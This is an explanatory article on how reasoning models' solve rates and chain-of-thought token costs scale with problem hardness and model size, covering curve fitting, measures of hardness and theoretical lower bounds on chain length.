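# How solve rate and token cost scale with problem hardness and model size in reasoning models

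## Reasoning models, token cost and the two curves to be measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text between a question and the final answer. Long chains help a great deal on mathematics and programming, but they also cost money, because providers charge for all the text a model generates, including the chain of thought. How often a model answers correctly and how much text it generates both depend on the problem's hardness and the model's size. Researchers have begun to measure these two relationships together, on problems whose hardness they can set in advance.

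### Models, tokens and chains of thought

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, take their values from training on text. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it generates them one at a time, computing each from everything before it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the arithmetic for one token at about 2N operations, provided the text so far is not too long. A token from a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 47 times the arithmetic of a token from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a bare token count is a poor way to compare what two models of different sizes cost to run. (Some very large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the active part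 is what counts.)

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a sampling temperature near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, while higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Two runs on the same question can diverge early and end in different answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 79.8% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) on a single attempt, as DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). With 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of them at least once. A model therefore has some probability of solving a given problem, and estimating that probability takes many runs.

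The long chains come largely from reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The developer lets the model attempt each question several times, has a program check the results, and adjusts the parameters to make attempts that score above the question's average more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and rewarded a correct final answer and a correct format. The reward did not depend on length, but the chains grew steadily longer over training as AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the cap late in training, length and accuracy both jumped. So the length of a chain of thought depends on how the developer set up the training as well as on the problem.

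Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1 and trained six existing open models on them, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, without applying reinforcement learning to the students. These DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are useful for studying the effect of size because they share a teacher, although their base models come from two families, Qwen and Llama. On AIME 2024, the Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% of the problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student solved 70.0%.

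### The two curves

Exam scores like these average over problems of very different hardness, so they don't show whether the 70-billion-parameter student is no better than the 32-billion one or whether the exam just had too few problems that separate them.

A cleaner approach is to vary the size of a single task, such as adding up a list of numbers. Each list is an instance, and the number of entries, n, is the instance size. n serves as the hardness proxy, a measurable stand-in for how hard the instance is. The experimenter generates many instances at each n, runs the model on them, and records whether each answer is right and how many tokens the model generated.

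The first curve plots the solve rate, the fraction of instances answered correctly, against instance size n. It falls as n grows, but not necessarily to zero, because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives a solve rate of 50% at any instance size. This minimum is called the guessing floor. The second curve plots output length, including both the chain of thought and the answer, against n, and it generally rises. Comparing these curves across model sizes N shows whether larger models keep solving larger instances and whether they use fewer tokens to do so. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) plotted both sets of curves for five of the distilled DeepSeek models on four simple tasks.

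There was already decent evidence that output length increases with problem hardness. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which had no comparable reasoning training, solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens. However, DeepSeek ordered the problems by solve rate, so one of the two quantities being studied was used to define hardness. A hardness proxy fixed before any model runs avoids this problem.

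In experiments cited in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the amount of reasoning first rose with problem complexity and then declined, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Any smooth rising curve for output length therefore describes only the range where someone measured it.

### Exponential decay, power laws and how to tell them apart

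Laber and colleagues describe the first curve as an exponential decay and the second as a power law. Written out, with "start" for the solve rate at the smallest sizes:

solve rate = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

output length = A × n^α

In the first formula, ν is the decay scale, the increase in instance size over which the solve rate minus the floor shrinks by a factor of e, to about 37% of its previous value. A larger ν means the solve rate falls more slowly as instances grow, so ν can serve as a measure of capability. In the second formula, the exponent α sets how steeply length grows, and the prefactor A sets the overall level.

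The two forms behave very differently. Under exponential decay, *adding* a fixed amount to n multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Under a power law, *multiplying* n by a fixed amount does. Take an invented model with no guessing floor, a start of 100% and a decay scale of 100, which generates 1,000 tokens at n = 100 with an exponent of 0.5:

| Instance size n | Solve rate (exponential decay, ν = 100) | Output length (power law, α = 0.5) |
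|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1,000 tokens |
| 200 | 14% | 1,414 tokens |
| 400 | 1.8% | 2,000 tokens |
| 800 | 0.03% | 2,828 tokens |

Each doubling of n multiplies the length by 1.41. The solve rate loses a larger share with each doubling, because each doubling adds more to n than the last. From the first row to the last, the length nearly triples while the solve rate drops about a thousandfold. For large instances, the number of tokens needed to get a correct answer therefore depends far more on the falling solve rate than on the length.

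Both forms become straight lines on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. An exponential decay is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, with slope −1/ν in natural logarithms. A power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, with slope α. The floor must be subtracted before plotting. With yes-or-no questions and ν = 100, a model that starts at 100% scores 68%, 57% and 52.5% at sizes 100, 200 and 300, which form a flattening curve on a logarithmic axis. Subtracting 50 gives 18.4, 6.8 and 2.5, each about 37% of the one before. The line is straight only if the experimenter subtracts the correct floor.

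Checking for a straight line on a log plot is also a weak test, since many curves look straight over a short range. It is better to fit both a power law and an exponential and compare the errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) did this for small language models trained on random walks through a network. A power law in model size had an average squared error between six and seven times smaller than the best exponential, and a power law in the amount of data had one 24 times smaller. Even a much better fit supports the power law only over the range tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a power law as an empirical model of one regime, because the slope can differ in another. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws that held over six orders of magnitude in model size, whereas the step from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters covers less than two.

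A power law is sublinear when its exponent lies between 0 and 1, so that the output grows less than in proportion to the input. This is an advantage for output length, since a list twice as long takes less than twice the tokens, but a drawback for capability. On the addition task, Laber and colleagues estimate that the decay scale ν grows as N^0.69, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies ν by 2^0.69, or about 1.61. Doubling ν takes about 2.7 times the parameters, and so about 2.7 times the arithmetic per token.

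### Paying once and paying per query

The best-known scaling laws concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the model's loss, or prediction error, falls as a power law in parameters, data and computing power. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%. They advised putting most of any extra computing budget into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same computing budget. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 with a chart showing that accuracy rose with the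 computing power used to answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, followed in January 2025 with downloadable parameters, so outsiders could run their own measurements.

A developer pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over every later use of the model. The cost of a chain of thought can't be spread this way, because the model generates a new one for each query. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls this "un-amortized inference".

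Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token and generation about 2N, so generating three tokens takes roughly as much arithmetic as training on one. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per answer on those competition problems, so about five billion answers would match the arithmetic of pretraining. At GPT-4o's 711 tokens per answer, it would take about 62 billion. This comparison probably understates the hardware time needed for generation, because generation speed usually depends on how fast the hardware can move data out of memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

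Small studies point the same way. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, treats training as a fixed cost that the cost of inference (running the finished model) soon overtakes, making inference the deciding factor. In a worked example from *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling machine-learning hardware, a 70-billion-parameter model generates eight reasoning steps instead of one. Each answer takes 6.5 times as long, and a service handling the same number of queries per second needs about eight times the hardware.

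*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a standard benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times more per query. Ordinary models told to reason step by step also generated more tokens on harder questions, and the relative increase was about the same as for reasoning models, which started from a higher level. In power-law terms, this looks like a larger prefactor for reasoning models with a similar exponent, though the study compared difficulty grades and did not control instance size.

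Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on benchmarks. Many 2026 models have an effort setting that lets the user buy more reasoning tokens, with diminishing returns. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium to extra-high effort raised its score by 2.3 percentage points on AIME 2025 and lowered it by half a point on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The two curves come from a different experiment, which keeps the effort setting fixed and makes the problems larger.

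### The order of a measurement

1. The experimenter chooses a hardness proxy, ideally one that is known before any model runs.
2. Theory supplies an expectation. Some tasks provably need a chain of thought that grows with the instance, and a measured length means more next to such a bound.
3. Fresh instances at each size go to every model at a fixed temperature, with a token cap that counts runaway chains as failures. A program checks the answers and logs the lengths.
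4. A fit to the solve rates gives each model's floor and decay scale, and then the exponent that ties the decay scale to N.
5. A second fit, usually to correct answers only, gives the prefactor and exponent of output length. Leaving out the failures can bias this one, because the longest chains may be the ones that hit the cap.
6. If larger models use tokens more economically, the prefactor or the exponent should shrink as N grows, and the experimenter tests for that directly.
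7. Solve rate and length then combine into a cost per correct answer, with failed runs on the bill. A model that is brief and usually wrong can turn out to be the expensive one.
8. Last comes the comparison with other models and with problems nobody designed for the purpose, where hardness does not arrive as a single number.

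## Choosing a measure of hardness

The shapes of the solve-rate and token-cost curves depend on how hardness is measured. The same runs can show a gentle slope on one measure and a sharp change on another. An experimenter can compute some measures from the problem itself before running any model, while others require observing people or models attempt the problem.

### Instance size, and why equal n is not equal hardness

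Instance size n is the easiest proxy for hardness to obtain, and a larger instance of the same task is nearly always harder. Laber and colleagues use it for all four of their tasks.

Problems arise when comparing different tasks, such as index lookup, addition and parity from that study and the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1.

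| Task | One step | Steps at n = 100 | Steps at n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index lookup: return the entry at a given position | one access | 1 | 1 |
| Addition: sum the list | one sum | 99 | 199 |
| Parity: is the number of ones even or odd? | one bit | 100 | 200 |
| Tower of Hanoi: list the moves | one move | 2^100 − 1, about 1.3 × 10^30 | 2^200 − 1, about 1.6 × 10^60 |

Laber and colleagues stop a run at 75,000 tokens. Even at one token per move, that leaves room for 16 disks.

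The smaller numbers in the table also leave out differences. Index lookup takes one access only if the solver can jump to the position. A solver that counts along the list may need 100 steps, so Laber and colleagues put the time somewhere between constant and proportional to n. Addition and parity take almost the same number of steps, yet the same study classes parity as easy and addition as probably hard under BAPO, a theory of how many chain-of-thought tokens a model needs. The number of steps can also vary between instances of one task. The standard procedure for checking brackets stops at the first mismatch, so a badly nested string of 100 brackets might take ten steps or the full hundred.

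Changing the axis also changes the shape of a curve. A model with the same small chance of error at every step could have a solve rate of e^(−steps/1000). Its solve rate on Tower of Hanoi would decay as a smooth exponential when plotted against moves. Plotted against disks, it would appear to collapse, from 94% at 6 disks to 77% at 8, 36% at 10 and under 2% at 12. On addition, the same model would still score 99% at n = 12. A reader who saw only the plot against disks might conclude that the model suddenly starts to fail at around ten disks, even though its error rate per step is constant.

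Whether a model's output length grows sublinearly with hardness can depend on whether hardness is measured by input size n or by the number of steps needed to solve the problem. If length grows as steps^β and the number of steps grows as n^k, then length grows as n^(kβ). For example, comparing every pair of entries in a list of length n takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, so k is about 2. If output length grows as the square root of the number of steps, it therefore grows about linearly with n.

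### The shortest correct solution

The obvious repair is to count steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define the complexity κ of a question x as

κ(x) = min { ℓ(τ) : v(x, τ) = 1 }

Here τ is a sequence of elementary steps, ℓ(τ) is its length, and v is a checker that returns 1 when τ is a valid solution of x. An elementary step is one transition of a fixed Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. If no solution exists, κ is infinite. The definition does not involve a language model, which makes κ attractive as a measure of hardness.

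κ, the number of steps in the shortest solution, is usually impossible to compute. Any known solution gives only an upper limit. Proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter sequence of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 steps. Some tasks have a proof that avoids this search. For parity, a solution must read every bit, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. A competition problem generally has no such proof. κ also depends on the machine. Looking up an item by its index can take one step on some machines, but a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach position 50, which takes far more.

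Zhang and colleagues get around this by ordering questions by hardness without measuring it. They wrote 40 seed questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and turned each into 30 variants, where variant N applies the same update N times. They also threw out seeds whose answers repeat in a cycle, because a model could guess those without working through the updates.

The ordering still assumes there is no other shortcut, and at least one of the paper's sample questions seems to have one. In that question, an enzyme converts one unit of substrate per tick if a cofactor token is available, and a token comes back every k ticks. Simulating this takes N rounds, but the number of conversions after N ticks is the smallest of three numbers: the starting substrate, N, and the starting tokens plus (N − 1)/k rounded down. Anyone who spots the formula can answer variant 30 about as fast as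 variant 3. The number of repetitions measures the work of the obvious method, so it may not track κ, which measures the best method.

### Workload counted from the problem generator

A program that writes problems can also count the work it puts into them. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, do this for CogniLoad, a set of generated puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, lists statements that change their attributes under certain conditions, and asks about one person at the end. The workload is

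workload = condition clauses in all statements + update clauses in the statements that affect the queried person

Suppose a puzzle has 20 statements, each with two conditions and two updates. If five of them affect the queried person, the workload is 40 conditions plus 10 updates, or 50 clauses. If all 20 do, it is 80. The clause count reflects this difference, but the instance size n does not, because it is 20 in both cases.

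The formula assumes an ideal solver that checks every condition but tracks only one person, so it underestimates the work done by a model that tracks everybody. For other benchmarks, Kaiser and colleagues had to use coarser counts, such as the number of steps in the reference solution for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Those counts take only nine distinct values, which gives few points for fitting a curve.

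Where no count of the work exists, one paper uses a model-derived scale, which is the number of tokens used by the most token-efficient reference model that got the instance right. In a comparison on the counted workloads, the two scales ranked models by wordiness (average tokens per unit of work) in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. On whether a model's tokens per unit of work rise as the work grows, agreement stayed above 0.92 on three benchmarks but fell to 0.36 on GSM8K. Scaling studies try to measure that rise, so a model-derived scale can show which model is wordy but is risky as an axis for estimating an exponent.

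### Two kinds of complexity

A step count treats all steps alike, although one step may involve choosing between two possibilities and another among thousands. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, IJCNLP 2025) separates the number of steps from the number of possibilities by describing tasks as deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a fixed set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state. The run length is the number of moves the automaton makes, and its size is the number of states.

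The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. Summing digits modulo 3 instead of 2 adds a third state but keeps the run the same length, while an extra digit only lengthens the run. The run for summing 100 numbers between 0 and 100 is about as long as the run for parity on 100 bits, but the running total can take 10,001 values.

Lee, Rush and Vafa tested models ranging from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 on about ten tasks, including bracket checking, pointer tracking and multi-step arithmetic. For each model and configuration, they sampled many answers, grouped them by length and found the length at which accuracy peaked, which they call the critical length. They then varied run length and state count separately.

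Critical length rose with run length; the correlation averaged 0.80 across models and ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. Its correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23. So longer chains seem to help a model keep track of where it is in a long procedure, and a larger set of possibilities at each step makes little difference to the best length. The correlation with the number of states varied widely across models, though, from −0.88 to 0.84.

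This is decent support for using instance size to measure hardness within a task, because run length is often the same as instance size, as with the length of a bracket string. It doesn't settle the shape of the length curve, since a correlation of 0.80 fits a square-root curve about as well as a straight line. Lee, Rush and Vafa also point out that different automata can solve the same task with different run lengths, so run length, like a repetition count, depends on the method chosen.

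### Human difficulty

The hardness of exam questions can often be measured from people's results. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with difficulty scores based on secondary-school students' results. The scores come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

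These labels don't depend on the tested model, so a relationship between them and chain length is informative. The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains as human difficulty rose, even on problems it solved reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict the model's success from its internal activity before it began to write. The correlation between this predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Human difficulty is therefore a good guide to how much the model writes, but it becomes a poorer guide to where the model fails as reasoning effort increases.

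Response time is another human measure. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps to street-level photographs, sorts its examples into three bands by how long human annotators took. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer chains in each harder band, while 8-billion-parameter models with extra training on the task wrote chains of nearly constant length. That contrast would have been much harder to see on a difficulty scale built from the models' own chain lengths.

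Human labels do not measure how much more work a hard problem contains than a medium one, so an exponent fitted against them has no clear meaning. They also exist only for problems that people have already attempted, and models may have seen published problems in training.

### Pass rates and the circularity problem

For most collections of real problems, the easiest way to measure hardness is to run some models and see what they get wrong. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists four usual ways to score the difficulty of language-model data: training loss, perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a model), the results of a reference model, and length. The first three require running a model, and so does length if it is the length of a reasoning trace.

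A problem's pass rate predicts well whether an attempt at it will succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) predicted the outcome of each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 problems from the other attempts at the same problem, without using the question or the chain of thought. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt to use. The prediction still ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

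The pass rate is a poor horizontal axis for a solve-rate curve because it is itself a solve rate, estimated from a few other attempts. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 equally hard problems and tried each one four times, it would, by chance, fail about 63 problems all four times and solve another 63 all four times. Sorting by pass rate would then give a "hard" group with a solve rate of 0% and an "easy" group with a solve rate of 100%. On a fresh set of runs, both groups would return to about 50%.

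Average output length is also a circular measure of hardness, because it makes "harder problems take more tokens" true by definition. It can misrank problems too. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,197 tokens on a squaring question and 817 on a question that asked for a sum and then the same squaring, so length ranks the squaring alone as harder than both steps together.

In practice, the circularity is often partial and easier to miss. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, four reasoning models answer each question six times, and the difficulty score averages chain length, disagreement or error among the answers, and lack of confidence. Physicians agreed with 88.9% of the resulting easy, medium and hard labels, so the score may well sort cases sensibly. But chain length would rise with these labels partly because it was used to compute them. Measuring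 hardness by other models' pass rates reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because models with similar training tend to fail on similar questions.

Difficulty labels based on language models' success rates can also become outdated. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, followed a small mathematics model through reinforcement learning. As the model improved, these labels became harder to predict from its internal activity, while human labels became easier to predict. The two kinds of label came from different sets of problems, which may explain some of the contrast.

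Measuring hardness independently of chain length lets a study detect when the two are unrelated. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a written record of how A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solves it. They measured hardness by the number of A* operations. Chain length roughly followed that number on new mazes from the same generator, but the relationship disappeared on mazes from a different generator. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only five times, and some of its chains ran to the 32,000-token limit.

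Palod and colleagues conclude that chain length reflects a problem's distance from the training data more than its complexity. Their model had about 380 million parameters and learned only to imitate A*, so this is weak evidence about large reasoning models. But a study that measured hardness by chain length could not have reached this conclusion.

### The shortest chain that works

One could also define hardness as the least reasoning a model can get away with. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, propose the token complexity hypothesis. For each question and model, there is a threshold τ, the question's token complexity, such that

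the answer is correct if output length ≥ τ, and wrong otherwise

The wording of the chain shouldn't matter, provided it contains real reasoning.

To test this, they gave each question to a model with 31 different instructions, such as "be concise", "only use bullet points", "respond in Chinese", or limits on the number of words, so that the answers varied widely in length. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on three sets of 500 mathematics questions. For each question, they picked the token count that best separated right answers from wrong ones and recorded the share of answers on the correct side. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were right above roughly 53 tokens and wrong below, with two exceptions out of 31.

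The average share ranged from 89.8% to 97.4% across models and question sets. The thresholds also reproduced each instruction's overall accuracy with an average relative error between 1.4% and 6.3%. Because the instructions made answers longer or shorter, this is better evidence that length matters than a comparison of answers that happened to be long or short.

Still, the 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the threshold is chosen and scored on the same 31 answers. Even if correctness were a coin flip unrelated to length, the best threshold would classify about 63% of the answers correctly. Questions that a model nearly always solves inflate the figure further. If 28 of 31 answers are right, a threshold at the shortest answer scores 90% even without a threshold effect. That probably helps explain why the highest scores came from GSM8K, the easiest set. Fitting the threshold on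 some instructions and scoring it on the rest would be a fairer test.

If the thresholds are real, models waste a lot of tokens. GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens per question on MATH-500 when told to think step by step, and 505 when told to be concise. Lee, Che and Peng estimate that an average of 172 would be enough if each answer stopped exactly at its threshold. No one knows the thresholds in advance, so 172 is a theoretical limit.

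A more basic problem with token complexity as a hardness proxy is that it depends on the model. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had similar accuracy, 97% and 95%, but their average thresholds were 17.9 and 42.4 tokens. The thresholds are useful for comparing the two models, but they can't serve as a common hardness axis for both. The hypothesis also sets no upper limit on length, whereas Lee, Rush and Vafa found that accuracy falls again past the critical length. Both results could hold, since the instructions mostly produced answers of a few hundred tokens or less, and reasoning models often write thousands.

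Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, look for the shortest sufficient reasoning inside a single chain. They cut a finished chain at each line break, add a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and record the first point where the answer is correct. Most of their questions involve images. On many of the questions the models solved, that point came before any reasoning or soon after it began, but the models kept writing long afterwards. They conclude that chain length is a poor proxy for difficulty.

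This measure can make a problem look easy when the model only guessed correctly. A long chain gives the model many chances to answer, and the method keeps the first correct one. With four answer options and ten independent guesses, a model that knew nothing would be right at least once 94% of the time. Answers along a real chain are far from independent, so the true effect must be smaller. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet models reached a right answer and then lost it more often on free-form questions (24%, against 11% on multiple-choice). Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the free-form questions may differ in other ways.

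### Tests for a proxy

A usable proxy for hardness should be set before the run starts, so that the results can't influence it. It should be independent of the model under test, so that all models are measured on the same scale. It should be monotone, meaning that a higher value never marks an easier instance. It should also convert into steps, so that exponents can be compared across tasks.

| Proxy | Fixed before the run | Independent of the tested model | Monotone | Converts into steps |
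|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance size | yes | yes | usually, within one task | yes, given a procedure |
| Shortest correct solution | yes, where someone can compute it | yes | by definition | already in steps |
| Generator workload | yes | yes | for the assumed procedure | yes |
| Human labels | yes | yes | for people, less so for models | no |
| Pass rate | no | only if other models supply it | by construction | no |
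| Shortest sufficient chain | no | no | not guaranteed | into tokens only |

For generated tasks, the practical choice is to vary instance size and report both the step count and the procedure it assumes. The step count makes addition comparable with the Tower of Hanoi, and stating the procedure lets readers check for shortcuts. For exam questions and real work, no measure in the table passes every test. Human labels come closest. They can support a claim that reasoning chains get longer on harder problems, but not a claim about the scaling exponent.

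## Working out how many tokens a task requires

For some generated tasks, we can prove how fast the chain of thought must grow with instance size n before running any model. Under Lee, Che and Peng's token complexity hypothesis, every question has a minimum chain-of-thought length, which they estimate for one question and one model at a time. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how this minimum grows with n over a whole task, for any model that can use only a limited amount of information per token. They build on the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), an idealised language model that Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lost in Transmission*.

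### What may cross the cut

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text so far and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention lets the update at one token use earlier tokens but not later ones. The list at the last token determines the next token, so any information that matters to the answer has to reach that position.

BAPO turns this into a question about how much information has to travel. Cut the input anywhere into a prefix and a suffix. The computation at the prefix tokens can't depend on the suffix, so its results have to serve every possible continuation. Only two things may cross the cut:

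- a summary of the prefix, at most *a* bits long, which cannot depend on the suffix
- at most *b* individual prefix tokens with their positions, which an attention function selects by scoring each prefix token in light of the suffix

A final function h combines these with the suffix and has to produce the right answer:

h( f(x₁…x_k), G, x_{k+1}…x_n, k ) = correct answer, for every cut k

Here f computes the summary and G is the set of fetched tokens. If several tokens tie for the highest score, the answer must be correct whichever of them are fetched. Schnabel and colleagues call a task BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for every n, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

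Parity is easy because one bit is enough to summarize the prefix. If the input is 10110 followed by 01, the prefix has three ones, so its summary is "odd". The suffix adds one more, so the total is even. Index lookup needs one fetched token and no summary, because the input ends with the requested position and attention can go straight to that token. A summary alone would fail because it would have to cover every position the question might ask for. Any task that a finite automaton solves is easy too, because the summary only has to give the automaton's current state.

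Majority, the question of whether a list of bits has more ones than zeros, is hard because a summary that settles it has to include the number of ones so far. That number takes up to 7 bits for a list of 101 and 10 bits for a list of 1,000. The growth is slow, but no fixed number of bits is enough for every n. Schnabel and colleagues proved that fetching more tokens doesn't help, even if *b* grows almost in proportion to n. Addition looks similar, because the 10,001 possible running totals for 100 numbers take 14 bits, and longer lists need more.

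The definition is generous in that f and h can compute anything and token positions are always exact. Its central assumption is that real models have a small, fixed bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without reasoning, using 100 instances at each size. The models mostly did well on easy tasks at every size, but none did better than guessing on the three hard yes-or-no tasks at length 200. The pattern was the same for hotel reviews, where the models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones (a form of index lookup) than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

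### One step per token

A chain of thought gets around the limit by spreading the work over many steps. The extended model, BAPO-CoT, appends each generated token to the text and runs the same BAPO on the longer text to produce the next one. The same limits on what crosses a cut apply at every step.

Schnabel and colleagues proved that with 2 bits and 3 fetched tokens per step, this model can solve any problem that a computer can solve. The chain simulates a Turing machine by writing out a new copy of the machine's tape after every step, and each symbol of the new copy depends on only a few symbols of the old one. A long computation on a long tape therefore takes a huge number of tokens.

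To measure how short the chain can be, Tomlinson and colleagues define a task's BAPO token complexity as the number of chain tokens that the best constant-bandwidth BAPO-CoT needs on its worst instance of size n. They also limit the vocabulary size, because otherwise a single token could store the whole count of ones.

Their main result covers three BAPO-hard tasks:

- **Majority** on n bits needs a number of tokens at least proportional to n.
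- **Triplet matching** needs at least a number proportional to n as well. The input is a list of n integers, and the question is whether two of the earlier entries and the last one add up to a multiple of a given modulus.
- **Graph reachability** needs at least a number proportional to m, the number of edges. The input lists one-way connections between nodes, and the question is whether a path leads from one given node to another.

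"At least proportional" means that for large inputs the chain can't be shorter than some fixed fraction of n or m, written Ω(n) or Ω(m). O(n) means at most a fixed multiple of n. If the model keeps getting every majority instance right as n grows, the exponent α in the power law for output length can't stay below 1.

### Two inputs that look the same

The proof constructs two inputs with different answers that produce the same chain. Majority with a one-bit summary shows how, leaving attention aside at first. Take three prefixes and two suffixes:

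| | Suffix 001 | Suffix 011 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix 111 | 4 ones, 2 zeros: yes | 5 ones, 1 zero: yes |
| Prefix 011 | 3 ones, 3 zeros: no | 4 ones, 2 zeros: yes |
| Prefix 001 | 2 ones, 4 zeros: no | 3 ones, 3 zeros: no |

One bit allows only two different summaries, so at least two of the three prefixes have the same summary. For any such pair, the correct answer for one of the suffixes is "yes" with one prefix and "no" with the other. The final function receives the same summary and suffix both times, so it gives the same answer and is wrong once. With *a* bits, the same argument needs 2^a + 1 prefixes.

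Attention could still fetch a token that tells the two prefixes apart. To prevent this, the proof adds masking tokens, extra zeros and ones in equal numbers that are identical in every prefix. The attention function is fixed in advance, so whoever constructs the inputs can work out which tokens and positions it would score highest and put the masking tokens there. Attention then fetches only tokens that both inputs share.

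When the model generates a chain of thought, the final function receives the same summary, fetched tokens and suffix for both inputs at the first step, so the first chain token is the same. Adding that token to both suffixes keeps them identical. The attention function may then select other positions, but more masking tokens can cover those too. The two chains therefore match at every step and end in the same answer.

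Each step of the chain uses up some room in the input for masking tokens, and the argument works only while there is room left. A chain much shorter than the input leaves plenty of room, but the masking tokens no longer fit once the chain reaches a certain fraction of the input length n.

For triplet matching, the prefixes contain different sets of matching pairs. For reachability, they consist of parallel paths that cross over differently at one layer, so the same starting node leads to different ends in different prefixes. In both cases there are more prefixes than summaries.

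The same bookkeeping shows how small the guaranteed fraction can be. For a bits and b fetched tokens, the construction needs at most 2 × b × 2^a × (2^a + 1) masking tokens per step. With one bit and one fetched token, that is 12, so a chain shorter than about n/12 must fail on some input. With five of each, it is 10,560, and the guaranteed minimum of about n/10,560 is less than one token for any list under 10,000 entries. A model with a 7-bit summary could solve majority on 101 bits without a chain. The theorem is asymptotic, and the input length at which its bound starts to matter depends on a bandwidth that nobody has measured directly.

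### How long is long enough

To find out whether these minimum lengths are realistic, Tomlinson and colleagues also looked for short chains that work. The original model has a loophole. If the chain copies the input, a complete copy lies on one side of the cut, wherever the cut falls. Since f and h have unlimited computing power, that side can solve the problem at once. Any yes-or-no problem would then take n + 1 tokens, including problems that no computer can decide.

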